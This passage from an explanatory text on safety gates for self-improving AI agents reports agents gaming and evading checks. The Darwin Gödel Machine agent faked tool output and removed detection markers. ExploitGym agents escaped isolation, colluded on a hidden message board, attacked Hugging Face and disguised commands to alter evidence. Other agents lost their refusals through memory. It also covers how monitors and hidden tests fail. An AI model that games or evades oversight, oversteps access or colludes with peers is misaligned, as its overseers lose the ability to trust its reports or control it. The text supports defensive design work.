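Fifty bad changes can be acceptable if each does little harm and later changes can make up for it. An agent that adopts slightly worse wording for its search queries will take longer to find things until better wording replaces it. But if one of the fifty changes makes the agent delete the only copy of a file, the other 950 won't restore it. The stricter limit also suits changes that later versions inherit, like the standing instruction to skip certificate checks, and changes to backups or permission rules, which protect against other mistakes. A designer could use TRUST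 for prompts and a strict error budget for any script that can delete or send something.

A tolerance can let small losses add up. With $\varepsilon$ at 10 points, an agent could accept nine changes in a row that each lose 9 points, for a total loss of 81, and none of them would count as bad. Jean Feng and colleagues (2021), cited by Wu, Yin and colleagues, studied this kind of gradual decline in medical prediction software and called it "bio-creep". A designer can guard against it by also comparing each candidate with the original version.

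Neither guarantee measures how bad a bad change is, so a gate for dangerous changes also needs a safety test that every change must pass, no matter how much it improves the average.

### Can a safety gate keep accepting changes forever?

An agent that keeps improving indefinitely needs a gate that almost never lets in an unsafe change but doesn't stop accepting safe ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that no gate based on classification can do both. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change in round $n$, and $\text{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires that

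$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The first condition keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite, even if every proposal is unsafe. The second means that if safe proposals keep coming, the expected number the gate accepts grows without limit.

The theorem has four main premises:

- *Overlap.* The gate decides from some measurements of the candidate, and any measurements that a safe change can produce could also come from an unsafe one.
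- *Fixed overlap.* The measurements don't become better and better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones as the rounds go on.
- *Quickly falling risk.* The false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p > 1$.
- *Continuous changes.* The agent changes numbers such as model weights, and doesn't choose from a finite list.

Under these premises, a standard inequality (Hölder's) gives

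$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ is less than 1. As the gate becomes stricter with unsafe changes, it also has to reject more safe ones. If the risk falls as fast as the third premise says, $\beta$ can be close enough to 1 for the right-hand side to have a finite sum too. The gate then accepts only finitely many safe changes on average.

For example, suppose the gate judges each proposed change by a single score. Scores for unsafe changes follow a bell curve around 0, and scores for safe ones follow a bell curve around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. To accept only 1% of unsafe changes, the gate must require a score of at least 2.33, which only 9.2% of safe changes reach. If it may accept only one unsafe change in a million, it accepts about one safe change in 11,500. Over a million rounds at that level, it would accept about 87 safe changes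 even if every proposal were safe. If the permitted risk in round $n$ instead falls as $0.05/[n(n+1)]$, the expected number of safe changes accepted is less than one, however long the gate runs.

Scrivens notes that the theorem doesn't cover risks that fall only just fast enough for their sum to stay finite, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$. With such risks, some gates could meet both conditions, though they would accept safe changes very slowly. The inequality is well established, so the theorem's practical importance depends mainly on whether real gates satisfy its premises.

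### Classifiers that see only the weights

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), also by Scrivens, tests the argument on a simulated robot that has to avoid three obstacles and is steered by a neural network with 240 parameters. About 19% of random changes to a safe network left it safe. None of the eighteen classifiers used to separate safe changes from unsafe ones met both conditions. One classified all its training examples correctly but let in more than 50 unsafe changes afterward. Another rejected every change after the 42nd round.

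These experiments don't really test the theorem. A run of a few hundred rounds can't show whether an infinite sum is finite, and most of the classifiers used a fixed threshold, so their errors would have kept adding up whether or not the theorem is true.

The classifiers also had very little information, because their input was each network's weights, or summaries of them, with no data on how the network steered the robot. In three other simulated robots, Scrivens found that safe and unsafe networks differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on such measurements. Scrivens also tried three other gates that ran the full safety test on every candidate. Over 200 rounds, two of them accepted no unsafe changes while accepting 37 and 78 safe ones. The full test took 410 milliseconds per candidate, which is slow for a check inside a fast training loop but would be trivial for an agent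 that adopts one new script a day.

### Accepting only changes within a safe radius

Scrivens's alternative doesn't try to classify changes. It begins with a network that has passed the full safety test, in which the robot never came closer than a margin $m$ to any obstacle. Let $L$ be the sensitivity, a limit on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts new weights $\theta$ only if they are close enough to the tested weights $\theta_0$:

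$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path then shifts by less than $L \times m/L = m$, so the robot can't hit an obstacle in any of the tested scenarios. SafeMDP used the same reasoning to certify points on a trail, but with distances between places instead of between versions of the agent.

In the first experiment, the margin was 0.326 and the sensitivity was 44.57, which gave a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 small random changes it received, and none was unsafe. But the classifiers were given changes about 30 times larger. A typical change of that size would have moved the weights 21 times as far as the radius, so the gate would have accepted almost none of them.

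The improvements were correspondingly small. Within a single radius, the system could raise the robot's score by at most 2.95%. It could go further by running the full safety test again near the edge and computing a new radius from there. Ten such steps raised the score by 10.4%, but in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the margin shrank from 0.36 to 0.05. The results were better with a simulated arm, whose margin grew as it improved.

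This gate meets the requirement to accept safe changes forever, but those changes could all be small variations of the same network. Lasting improvement beyond the first radius requires repeating the full test.

The guarantee also depends on the sensitivity $L$, as SafeMDP's did. For these gains, Scrivens estimated $L$ from random trial changes and multiplied the largest value by 2.5. A provable value is usually much larger. In a separate comparison with a 240-parameter network, the radius based on the proven value was about a twelfth of the radius based on the estimate. When Scrivens added obstacles near the simulated arm, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes because the estimated sensitivity was too low.

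Scrivens also applied the method to a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, again with an estimated sensitivity. The gate accepted 79% of 200 training steps without a new safety test, and the final model passed, but the test had only ten prompts. Staying within a radius of a version that passed such a weak test gives no protection against problems the test missed. In a repeat with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full tests failed, and so did the final model.

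### A gate that gathers more evidence

It is reasonable to assume that measurements of safe and unsafe changes overlap by a fixed amount if a classifier looks only at weights. A gate that runs the candidate can reduce the overlap by running more tests. Scrivens's theorem applies to gates that change over time only if there is an upper limit on how well the measurements separate safe from unsafe changes, and adding more tests can push the separation past any such limit.

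Suppose a change is unsafe if it makes the agent fail at least 1% of safety tests. In round $k$, the gate runs $n_k$ fresh tests and accepts the change only if the agent passes them all. An unsafe change gets through with probability at most $0.99^{n_k}$, so the gate needs

$$0.99^{n_k} \le \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

That takes 368 tests in round 1, 1,216 in round 100 and 3,048 in round one million. The probability of ever accepting an unsafe change stays below 5%. A change with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass 96% of the time in round 1 and still 74% in round one million. Its probability of passing falls so slowly that the sum over all rounds is infinite, so this gate meets both of Scrivens's conditions.

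Wu, Yin and colleagues prove a limit similar to Scrivens's for their own gate. The gate will eventually stop accepting changes if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt is capped. The result may not cover a gate with growing evidence, they add, but it does cover one that always uses the same 200 tasks.

This solution works only if the difference in failure rate between safe and unsafe changes doesn't shrink toward zero. If the safe proposals have a failure rate of 0.9%, the gate described above will reject nearly all of them. Another test could distinguish them from changes with a failure rate of 1%, but it would need about 100,000 runs in the first round alone. Halving the difference requires about four times as many runs, so the number needed rises faster as the safe proposals get closer to the limit.

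A fixed difference is easier to maintain for safety than for improvement. The agent can keep proposing clearly safe changes, but if its score runs from 0 to 1, at most 20 changes can each add 0.05, so later gains have to be smaller. If the gain available at attempt 100 were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the sample-size formula would require about two million paired tests instead of 20,100. The designers could switch to harder tasks, where large gains are possible again, but they would need a new budget or a separate argument that the old one still holds.

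Ruling out rare harm takes many tests in any case. If a failure in one run out of a million is unacceptable, the first round of the simple safety gate requires about 3.7 million tests without a failure. For such dangers, it is usually easier to limit the damage a bad change can do, for example by keeping backups that the agent cannot reach.

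## Why a detected failure can keep running

When a gate rejects a candidate, the incumbent usually keeps running. That is fine as long as the incumbent is safe. But an incumbent that passed every test can become unsafe when conditions change, and better tests can reveal that it was never safe.

Detecting a failure in a test, creating a repaired version, selecting that version, and stopping the unsafe one are separate events, and none guarantees the next. A system can store a repaired version while the unsafe one keeps running. It can also stop an unsafe version before anyone has repaired it.

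### An experiment with permissions

The experiment in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these events. It tests small programs that need permission for what they do, using four kinds of task: reading data in a session, writing files inside an allowed folder, using a tool that requires approval, and acting with a simulated user's consent. Each test is a stream of requests mixed with changes in permission. For example, a program might receive the same request to publish something four times, with the user withdrawing consent after the second.

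A language model, called the editor, rewrites the program over several rounds and proposes two candidates in each. Its usual goal is to make the program cheaper to run, and its instructions always require it to respect the permission rules. The editor stays the same, so the experiment isolates changes in the programs and how the system chooses among them. Every history (a full run of successive versions) starts from a program that does everything correctly.

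The test environment independently works out which actions are allowed and records every action, so a program can't hide an unauthorized action by leaving it out of its output. The record also shows whether the program did the work it had permission to do, so a program that refused every request would be safe but wouldn't count as correct.

### A saved permission that goes out of date

Suppose a full permission check takes 12 units of work and the action takes 1. The initial program checks before every action, so ten requests take 130 units. The editor then finds a shortcut: the new program saves the result of the first check along with the version number of its access token, the digital key that carries the permission. On later requests it looks up the version number, which takes 1 unit, and repeats the full check only if the number has changed. The first request now takes 14 units and the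 other nine take 2 each, for a total of 32. As long as every change in permission also changes the version number, the shortcut is correct and the program passes all its tests.

The service then introduces delegated permission, under which a token is valid only while the permission it derives from is valid. Somebody revokes the original permission after the fourth request. The token's own version number doesn't change, so the program carries out the remaining six requests without permission. The initial program would have stopped after the fourth request.

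Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind after four rounds in 72 histories. Of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe, although they had passed all the earlier tests. The 24 programs edited by Qwen3 Coder, a weaker model, all remained correct, probably because it had found fewer shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail by leaving permitted work undone instead. All the initial programs still worked.

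### Choosing by old scores

These failures were easy to repair. When the system kept editing the incumbent and checked each version with the new tests, it ran no unsafe programs from the next round on. The failures lasted when the system instead chose earlier programs from an archive by their recorded scores.

Zhang and colleagues studied this in existing software, using OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs, and unmodified parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran 48 histories with GPT-5.6 Sol or Sonnet 4.5 as the editor and changed the permission rules after eight edits. When it relied on old scores, the system chose an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 histories, and it was still choosing the same 22 programs after 100 edits. The archive in each of those 22 histories also contained a correct program.

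In one history, the editor introduced the saved-permission shortcut at edit 3. The resulting program had a recorded score of 0.108 but would have scored zero on the new tests. The archive gained correct programs at edits 9 and 13, but the system kept choosing the one from edit 3. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the system switched to the program from edit 13 before the editor wrote anything new.

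The table compares the two ways of choosing after 60 edits. Neither the editor nor the selection process had access to the independent tests, which combined events in new ways.

| Scores used | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

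One of the three remaining failures shows what the original tests missed. The program saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision about request B look current. A test can reveal this flaw only if it checks B, changes the permissions, checks A, and then checks B again.

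It also matters which programs the system rechecks. In the 72 histories, the archive supplied both the program to run and the program to edit next. Rechecking only the programs chosen for editing left 22 unsafe programs running at the end. Rechecking only the programs chosen to run left none that were unsafe on the original tests and two that were unsafe on the independent tests.

The parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine used here have no step for refreshing scores when the tests change. Its developers evaluated it on fixed benchmarks, where old scores stay valid. Without that step, an archive of scored programs becomes dangerous when it supplies programs to a service whose rules can change. In a smaller experiment with Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules, relying on old scores led to an unsafe choice in 12 of 24 histories, while using current tests led to none.

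### Keeping an incumbent that has failed

Up-to-date tests are not enough if no version passes them. Let $w_{g-1}$ be the incumbent at the start of round $g$, and let $A_g$ be the set of versions that pass, out of the incumbent and the two candidates. A common rule for choosing the next version is

$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best version in } A_g & \text{if } A_g \text{ is not empty,} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if } A_g \text{ is empty.} \end{cases}$$

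If the incumbent and both candidates fail, the incumbent keeps running and the harm continues, even though the gate has detected the failure and correctly rejected both repairs.

In one consent history, a program from round 3 cut routine work from 1,584 units to 396 by reusing consent that might no longer be valid. From round 4 onward, it and every candidate failed the full tests, but it was still the incumbent in round 12. It took 15 unauthorized actions on the 24 hidden test streams.

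Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on 42 programs that had already failed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two repairs for every program. The incumbent and both repairs failed in 14 of the 84 attempts, six with GPT and eight with Sonnet. In all 14, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, while returning to the initial program ended the failure. Returning was bound to work because the initial program was correct, so the more informative result is how often both repairs failed, even with fairly capable editors.

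A better editor makes this situation rarer. In another experiment with 198 histories, full testing began in round 4. From then on, an unsafe program ran in 346 rounds, always after both candidates had failed and the system had kept the incumbent. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of these rounds, Sonnet 4.5 in one and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

Checking only the final versions can miss earlier failures. All 66 of Sonnet's histories in that experiment ended with a correct program, but in 39 of them an unsafe one had run earlier, nearly always before full testing began.

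### Which version to edit

The editor can revise a version other than the one that is running. To test whether the starting point matters, Zhang and colleagues gave 42 failed programs back to the models that had produced them (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder). After six rounds of editing the running program, 14 of the 42 histories were still unsafe. When the models revised the initial program instead, only one was. Both groups had the same tests, and both kept the running program when every version failed.

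The initial program was not itself a candidate, so the editor still had to produce a version that passed. That is probably easier starting from correct code, which the editor only has to avoid breaking, than from failed code, where it has to find the missing check. In one consent program, the missing check was a single comparison between the version number saved with the consent and the current one. Adding it stopped two unauthorized actions in a stream of four requests, but the repaired program asked the user every time, which raised the cost from 16 units to 50.

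The benefit of editing the initial program instead of the current one varied a lot between editors. Devstral repaired all its programs from either starting point, GLM showed a small difference, and Qwen accounted for most of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same 42 failures and repaired them all either way. Sonnet 4.5 left one program unsafe when it edited the current version and none when it edited the initial one.

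Even with GPT, the system ran a correct version in only 245 of 252 rounds when the editor worked on the current program, and in 243 when it worked on the initial one. With a fallback to the initial program, it ran a correct version in all 252. A good editor shortens the repair, but the system still needs a safe program to run until the repair is finished.

### How much improvement survives the checks

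A system could avoid these failures by never changing the initial program, but it would give up the savings. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off over 12 rounds in 288 matched histories for each method.

| Method | Fully correct at the end | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the incumbent, full tests from round 4 | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
| Edit the initial program, full tests from round 4 | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
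| Block unauthorized actions as they happen | 253 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |
| Fall back to an earlier version that still passes | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |

The largest saving comes partly from programs that skipped necessary checks. Blocking stopped every unauthorized action, much as permission rules would, but 35 of the programs left some of their permitted work undone. The last two methods still saved more than 43%, and every program was correct.

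These savings leave out the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of routine work, testing costs more than the improvements save. At 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests is about 37% lower than the initial program's with full testing and 35% lower with the fallback method. The reported figures imply that the savings cover the cost of testing after roughly six to eight batches. These figures exclude the cost of running the language model that writes the candidates.

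### Safety lost through memory, tools and training

The permission programs are small, and the environment specifies exactly what they may do. Failures are harder to notice when an agent changes its memory or weights, because the agent can get better at its tasks while becoming less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety before and after several kinds of self-improvement, using models that are now old.

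| What the agent changed | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of programming strategies | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Weights of a programming model | Refuses to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Division of work among several model calls | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights of an agent that operates a computer | Completes unsafe actions in risky situations | 39.5% | 55.3% |

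The changes to memory also raised the rate at which the agent fulfilled requests for malicious code from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's memories came from repairing ordinary software bugs.

Safety can also drop suddenly. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning.

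In the experiments with tools, agents made a tool for one task and reused it in a more sensitive one. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases were unsafe. For example, a tool for unpacking archives may work well until an archive contains a path that leads outside the chosen folder. Like the saved permission, the tool depends on an assumption that was true when the agent created it. Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most cautious model only refused to turn them into tools 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised the refusal rate to 69.0%.

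The attempted repairs rarely restored the original level of safety. Telling the programming agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised another model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before it began training itself. In both cases, going back to the old memory or weights would have been safer than using the repaired version, if somebody had kept a copy.

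Later experiments suggest that waiting doesn't help. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. On web tasks, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 17% to 22%. The rate stayed at 17% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories, so the longer text was not the cause. In a household simulation where the agents kept adding memories, none of the models returned to its initial level of safety. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse harmless ones.

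Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Practice Makes Unsafe* that saved skills can carry a failure into a new session. In their example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. In a later session, the agent sends the files again when a user asks only for the standard scripts. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests.

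Checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it reused them cut this harm from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%. But the agents also completed fewer of the harmless tasks in the new session, 40.7% instead of 53.3%. One part of the method retires skills after enough evidence of harm, so that the agent can no longer load them. Without this part, the agents retrieved unsafe skills in 17.3% of tasks instead of 8.7%, and harm rose from 4.0% to 5.3%.

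Removing the original skill may not stop the failure if the agent has already copied the unsafe step into other skills. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs reach everything derived from a bad change or last once the agent starts learning again.

### What should run next

These results support a rule for choosing what runs, which the system should apply whenever it has a new candidate or the conditions change:

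1. Test the incumbent and the candidates under the present rules, with the present tests.
2. If any of them pass, run the best one.
3. If none pass, run an earlier version that passes the same tests now.
4. If no earlier version passes either, pause until a repair does.

The word "now" in step 3 matters because a program that passed the old tests can fail under new rules. From each of the 72 archives, Zhang and colleagues took the program that had most recently passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes.

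The initial program can fail too. In a separate experiment with 24 histories, a new requirement for receipts invalidated every stored program, including the initial one. The editor produced a working repair within one round in 23 histories and needed two rounds in the other. During that extra round, a system that kept the incumbent ran an unsafe program, while one that paused ran nothing.

Under this rule, the editor can still work on a failed version, as long as something else runs in the meantime. Retesting old versions also gives each one another chance to pass by luck, so those tests have to count against a statistical gate's error budget.

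The rule prevents unsafe execution only if someone outside the system correctly states what is allowed and the tests measure compliance correctly. Zhang and colleagues supplied both the statement and the tests, and in nearly all their experiments they also supplied a safe starting version. An agent that was never safe may have no safe version to fall back to.

The experiments also introduced each new rule together with tests for it, but a live service may change how permissions work without telling the people who maintain the tests. Suppose a program handles 200 requests an hour, 5% of them become unauthorized after such a change, and the new tests arrive three days later. By then the program has taken 720 unauthorized actions, and switching to a safe version doesn't reverse them. The designers can shorten the delay by recording which rules each test result depends on and retesting as soon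 as one of those rules changes.

Pausing, like quitting a task, can be dangerous. When it is, designers need a simple fallback that keeps the essential function going, and they have to retest it each time the rules change.

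## Tests that the agent can influence

Like the rule for what should run next, every damage bound depends on a measurement. SafeMDP needs readings of how safe a place is, STRATUS needs a severity score, and a gate needs test results. In each case the agent earns more, or a version of it survives, when the measurement comes out well. The measurement can then fail in three ways:

- *An incomplete measure* leaves out something that matters. The test data for the customer database contained no twins, so the faulty script passed without exploiting anything. A better set of tests would have caught the error.
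- *A measure exploited as written* gives a good score to something the designers didn't want. If the score counts the duplicate records that remain, an agent can get a perfect score by deleting every customer. (The restarts that satisfied a cloud benchmark also met only the letter of the test.) To notice this, somebody has to compare the result with the purpose of the task.
- *A measure that the agent alters* no longer reports what it used to. The agent might edit the program that counts duplicates, or the log that the program reads. Only a record outside the agent's reach can reveal this.

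A formal guarantee can hold in all three cases and still be worthless. The cloud application with four alerts, four violations and one unhealthy machine had a severity of 15. A plan that only switched off the four alerts would lower severity to 11, so STRATUS's rule would keep it. The theorem would still be true, but the application would be as broken as before, and later damage that only those alerts could detect would not raise the severity.

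Statistical gates have the same weakness, because they compare measured scores:

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{real gain} + \text{gain from gaming the test}.$$

A candidate that is 5 points worse at the real task but picks up 15 points by gaming the test would have a measured gain of 10 points. By the sample-size formula for the strict gate, about 2,400 paired tests would give it a 90% chance of acceptance at the first attempt, and more tests would raise that chance. An error budget covers only the errors that noise causes in tests the agent hasn't gamed.

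### The missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the system whose coding agents edit their own code, produced an early example of an altered measure. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that claimed to have run a tool, such as a set of tests, and made up the output. The researchers asked the system to fix this. The agent's software logged a special marker whenever a tool really ran, and a checking function used the markers to detect invented tool use.

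One version scored very well without solving the problem. The researchers inspected it and found that it had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the checking function had nothing to detect. They could trace the change because the system records its versions and their parents. They also saw more gaming when the agent could read the checking code.

The agent changed the evidence that the checking function read, without changing the function itself. That evidence came from code the agent was free to edit.

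### OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026

A much larger case occurred during security evaluations at OpenAI. One of them, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do and intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions through a shared service for installing software.

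METR, an outside evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the public description of ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of the later activity improved the score.

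METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that most of the agents already had the right flag, so they had no reason to keep looking for a solution.

Some agents also tried to alter the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. These were small trials, though METR could not rule out having missed larger ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in METR's transcripts.

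On July 19, an agent replaced parts of the running evaluation environment with versions it controlled, including connections that other agents were using. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters and reached credentials stored in its cloud. A security alert the same day led OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

Earlier training had probably encouraged this behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behavior more likely. OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident.

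The choice of tasks contributed too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up. Permission to quit, which made other agents safer with little downside, might have helped, but only if quitting did not score worse than cheating.

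A few days earlier, OpenAI had erased a previous message board when it rebuilt the software service after an outage. Agents running a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed soon set up a new one. Deleting the notes had not removed the habit, presumably because it was already in the model's weights.

The agents ran under unusual conditions, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production instructions and software reduced the tendency to break into other systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. However, this reduction depends on instructions, which did not stop the Darwin Gödel Machine from removing the markers.

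### Penalizing what an agent admits

Much of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, in which they discussed how to trick the scorer. They made little effort to hide this reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning.

Training that penalizes a model's reasoning could destroy the evidence it provides of forbidden shortcuts. Suppose a model takes 100 such shortcuts and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. If training penalizes every mention, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. If it still takes 100 but mentions only 20, mentions fall by 75%, while unmentioned shortcuts rise from 20 to 80.

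A designer who counted only the mentions would think the penalty was working. This is a good reason to keep some signals out of the reward and use them only to detect problems. For example, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What the agent must not be able to change

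Wu, Yin and colleagues use the term "protected verification layer" for the parts of the system that no candidate may change or bypass. In their design, this layer contains the test code, access to the test data, the rule for accepting a change and the record of the error budget. An agent that can edit the test code can award itself points, one that can read the data can memorize the answers, and one that can reset the budget record can keep trying until a change passes by chance. The agent's permissions also belong in the layer, because an agent that can extend them can reach all the other parts.

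The markers show that the layer must also include whatever produces the evidence. In the experiments on outdated permissions, the test environment produced it.

The layer protects the tests only as long as the agent can't break into it. The ExploitGym agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past OpenAI's controls, and the company now wants several independent barriers around such work. If two independent barriers each fail one time in a hundred, both will fail together one time in ten thousand. But if both rely on the same software service, a single flaw may open both.

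Even perfect protection against tampering doesn't fix flaws in the test itself. If a test only counts duplicate customer records, an agent that deletes every record would still get a perfect score, because no duplicates would remain.

### A separate judge

Designers can also have one system propose changes and another judge them. This stops an agent from approving its own work, but the two systems may share blind spots, especially if they run on the same model. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) found that one AI reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. METR had a similar problem when it had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to search the enormous transcripts. The searches missed some of the tampering.

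The judge must also have no private contact with the agent it judges. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their task but were inclined to help their peers. A judge built from the same model might be just as willing to help the agent it judges. An ordinary program can't be persuaded, but it can judge only what someone knew how to specify.

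### Hidden tests

An agent can't tailor a change to a test it has never seen. Iacob and colleagues divide their tasks into three groups. The agent may see its results on the first group when it edits its code. Results on the second group determine which versions are kept, and the third group is used only after the search ends. If a version does much better on the second group than on the third, the search has probably fitted the second group's tests, either by chance or by gaming them.

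Every acceptance or rejection reveals a little about the hidden tests, so they gradually leak. Hiding them also gives the agent a reason to look for them. Hiding the checking code reduced gaming in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the ExploitGym agents, uncertain about the scorer, tried to find out how it worked. The results may differ because the later agents were far more capable and had a way out of their sandbox. Hiding a test is therefore of limited use unless a protected layer keeps it hidden.

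A hidden test can also be incomplete. If none of its records belong to twins, keeping it secret won't reveal the faulty script.

### Evaluators that improve along with the agent

The safeguards so far are all meant to stop the agent from influencing the test. Iacob and colleagues argue that a fixed test eventually limits the agent's progress. Once nearly every version of the agent passes, the results no longer show which versions are better, and the agent has had plenty of time to find the test's weaknesses. For some kinds of work, such as writing a scientific paper, no ready-made test exists. Their system is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do too.

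In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the agents and the evaluators that judge them improve together, under strict rules:

1. The search runs in periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops challengers and scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have already graded. This set is called the anchor.
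3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the evaluator only if it scores higher on the anchor.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores under two standards are not comparable.

The scoring software never changes. To save work, the system re-scores old agents only when it needs them, and the epochs get longer as the search goes on. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, re-scoring adds at most two evaluations for every evaluation in the search.

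If $Q$ is an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and every estimate of it is off by at most $\eta$, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

If estimates can be off by up to 2 points, a new evaluator can be at most 4 points worse than the one it replaces. If the system makes new estimates each time, ten replacements could lower the standard by up to 40 points. Comparing the evaluators exactly, on the full set of examples, removes this problem.

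The best evidence for the method comes from programming, where ordinary software tests can check the final result. On held-out tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the best agent passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. The agents still had to pass fixed tests during the search, and the evolving code reviewer added a further score.

In the paper-writing test, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the new system and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search, which used about the same search resources. One of the four reviewers came from the new system. Without it, the figures would be 42% and 26%, so the improvement doesn't depend on that reviewer. However, no person has judged whether the papers are better.

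In mathematics, three graders gave the best co-evolved prover an average of 4.33 points out of 7 and an existing prover designed by people 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that had evolved with the prover, the co-evolved prover scored 4.03 and the existing one 4.08, so the whole advantage had come from that grader. The co-evolved prover also earned full marks less often, on 48.3% of its proofs compared with 55.0% for the existing prover. These differences are within the margin of error, but they show how an agent can appear to improve when its evaluator has developed alongside it.

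Changing the evaluator can also correct a bias. After each replacement, the system collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still matched 80% of the human decisions. A fixed reviewer would have stayed biased in favor of AI-written papers, and the writer could have kept benefiting from that.

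The system gives up some of the separation between agent and judge. In the DeepSWE experiment, 83% of the accepted changes edited code shared by the programmer and the reviewer. Iacob and colleagues see this as an advantage, since one improvement can help both. But a mistake in the shared code could weaken both in the same way. Freezing the reviewer protects it only until its next replacement, when the anchor has to detect the mistake.

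### Changing the test without losing the guarantee

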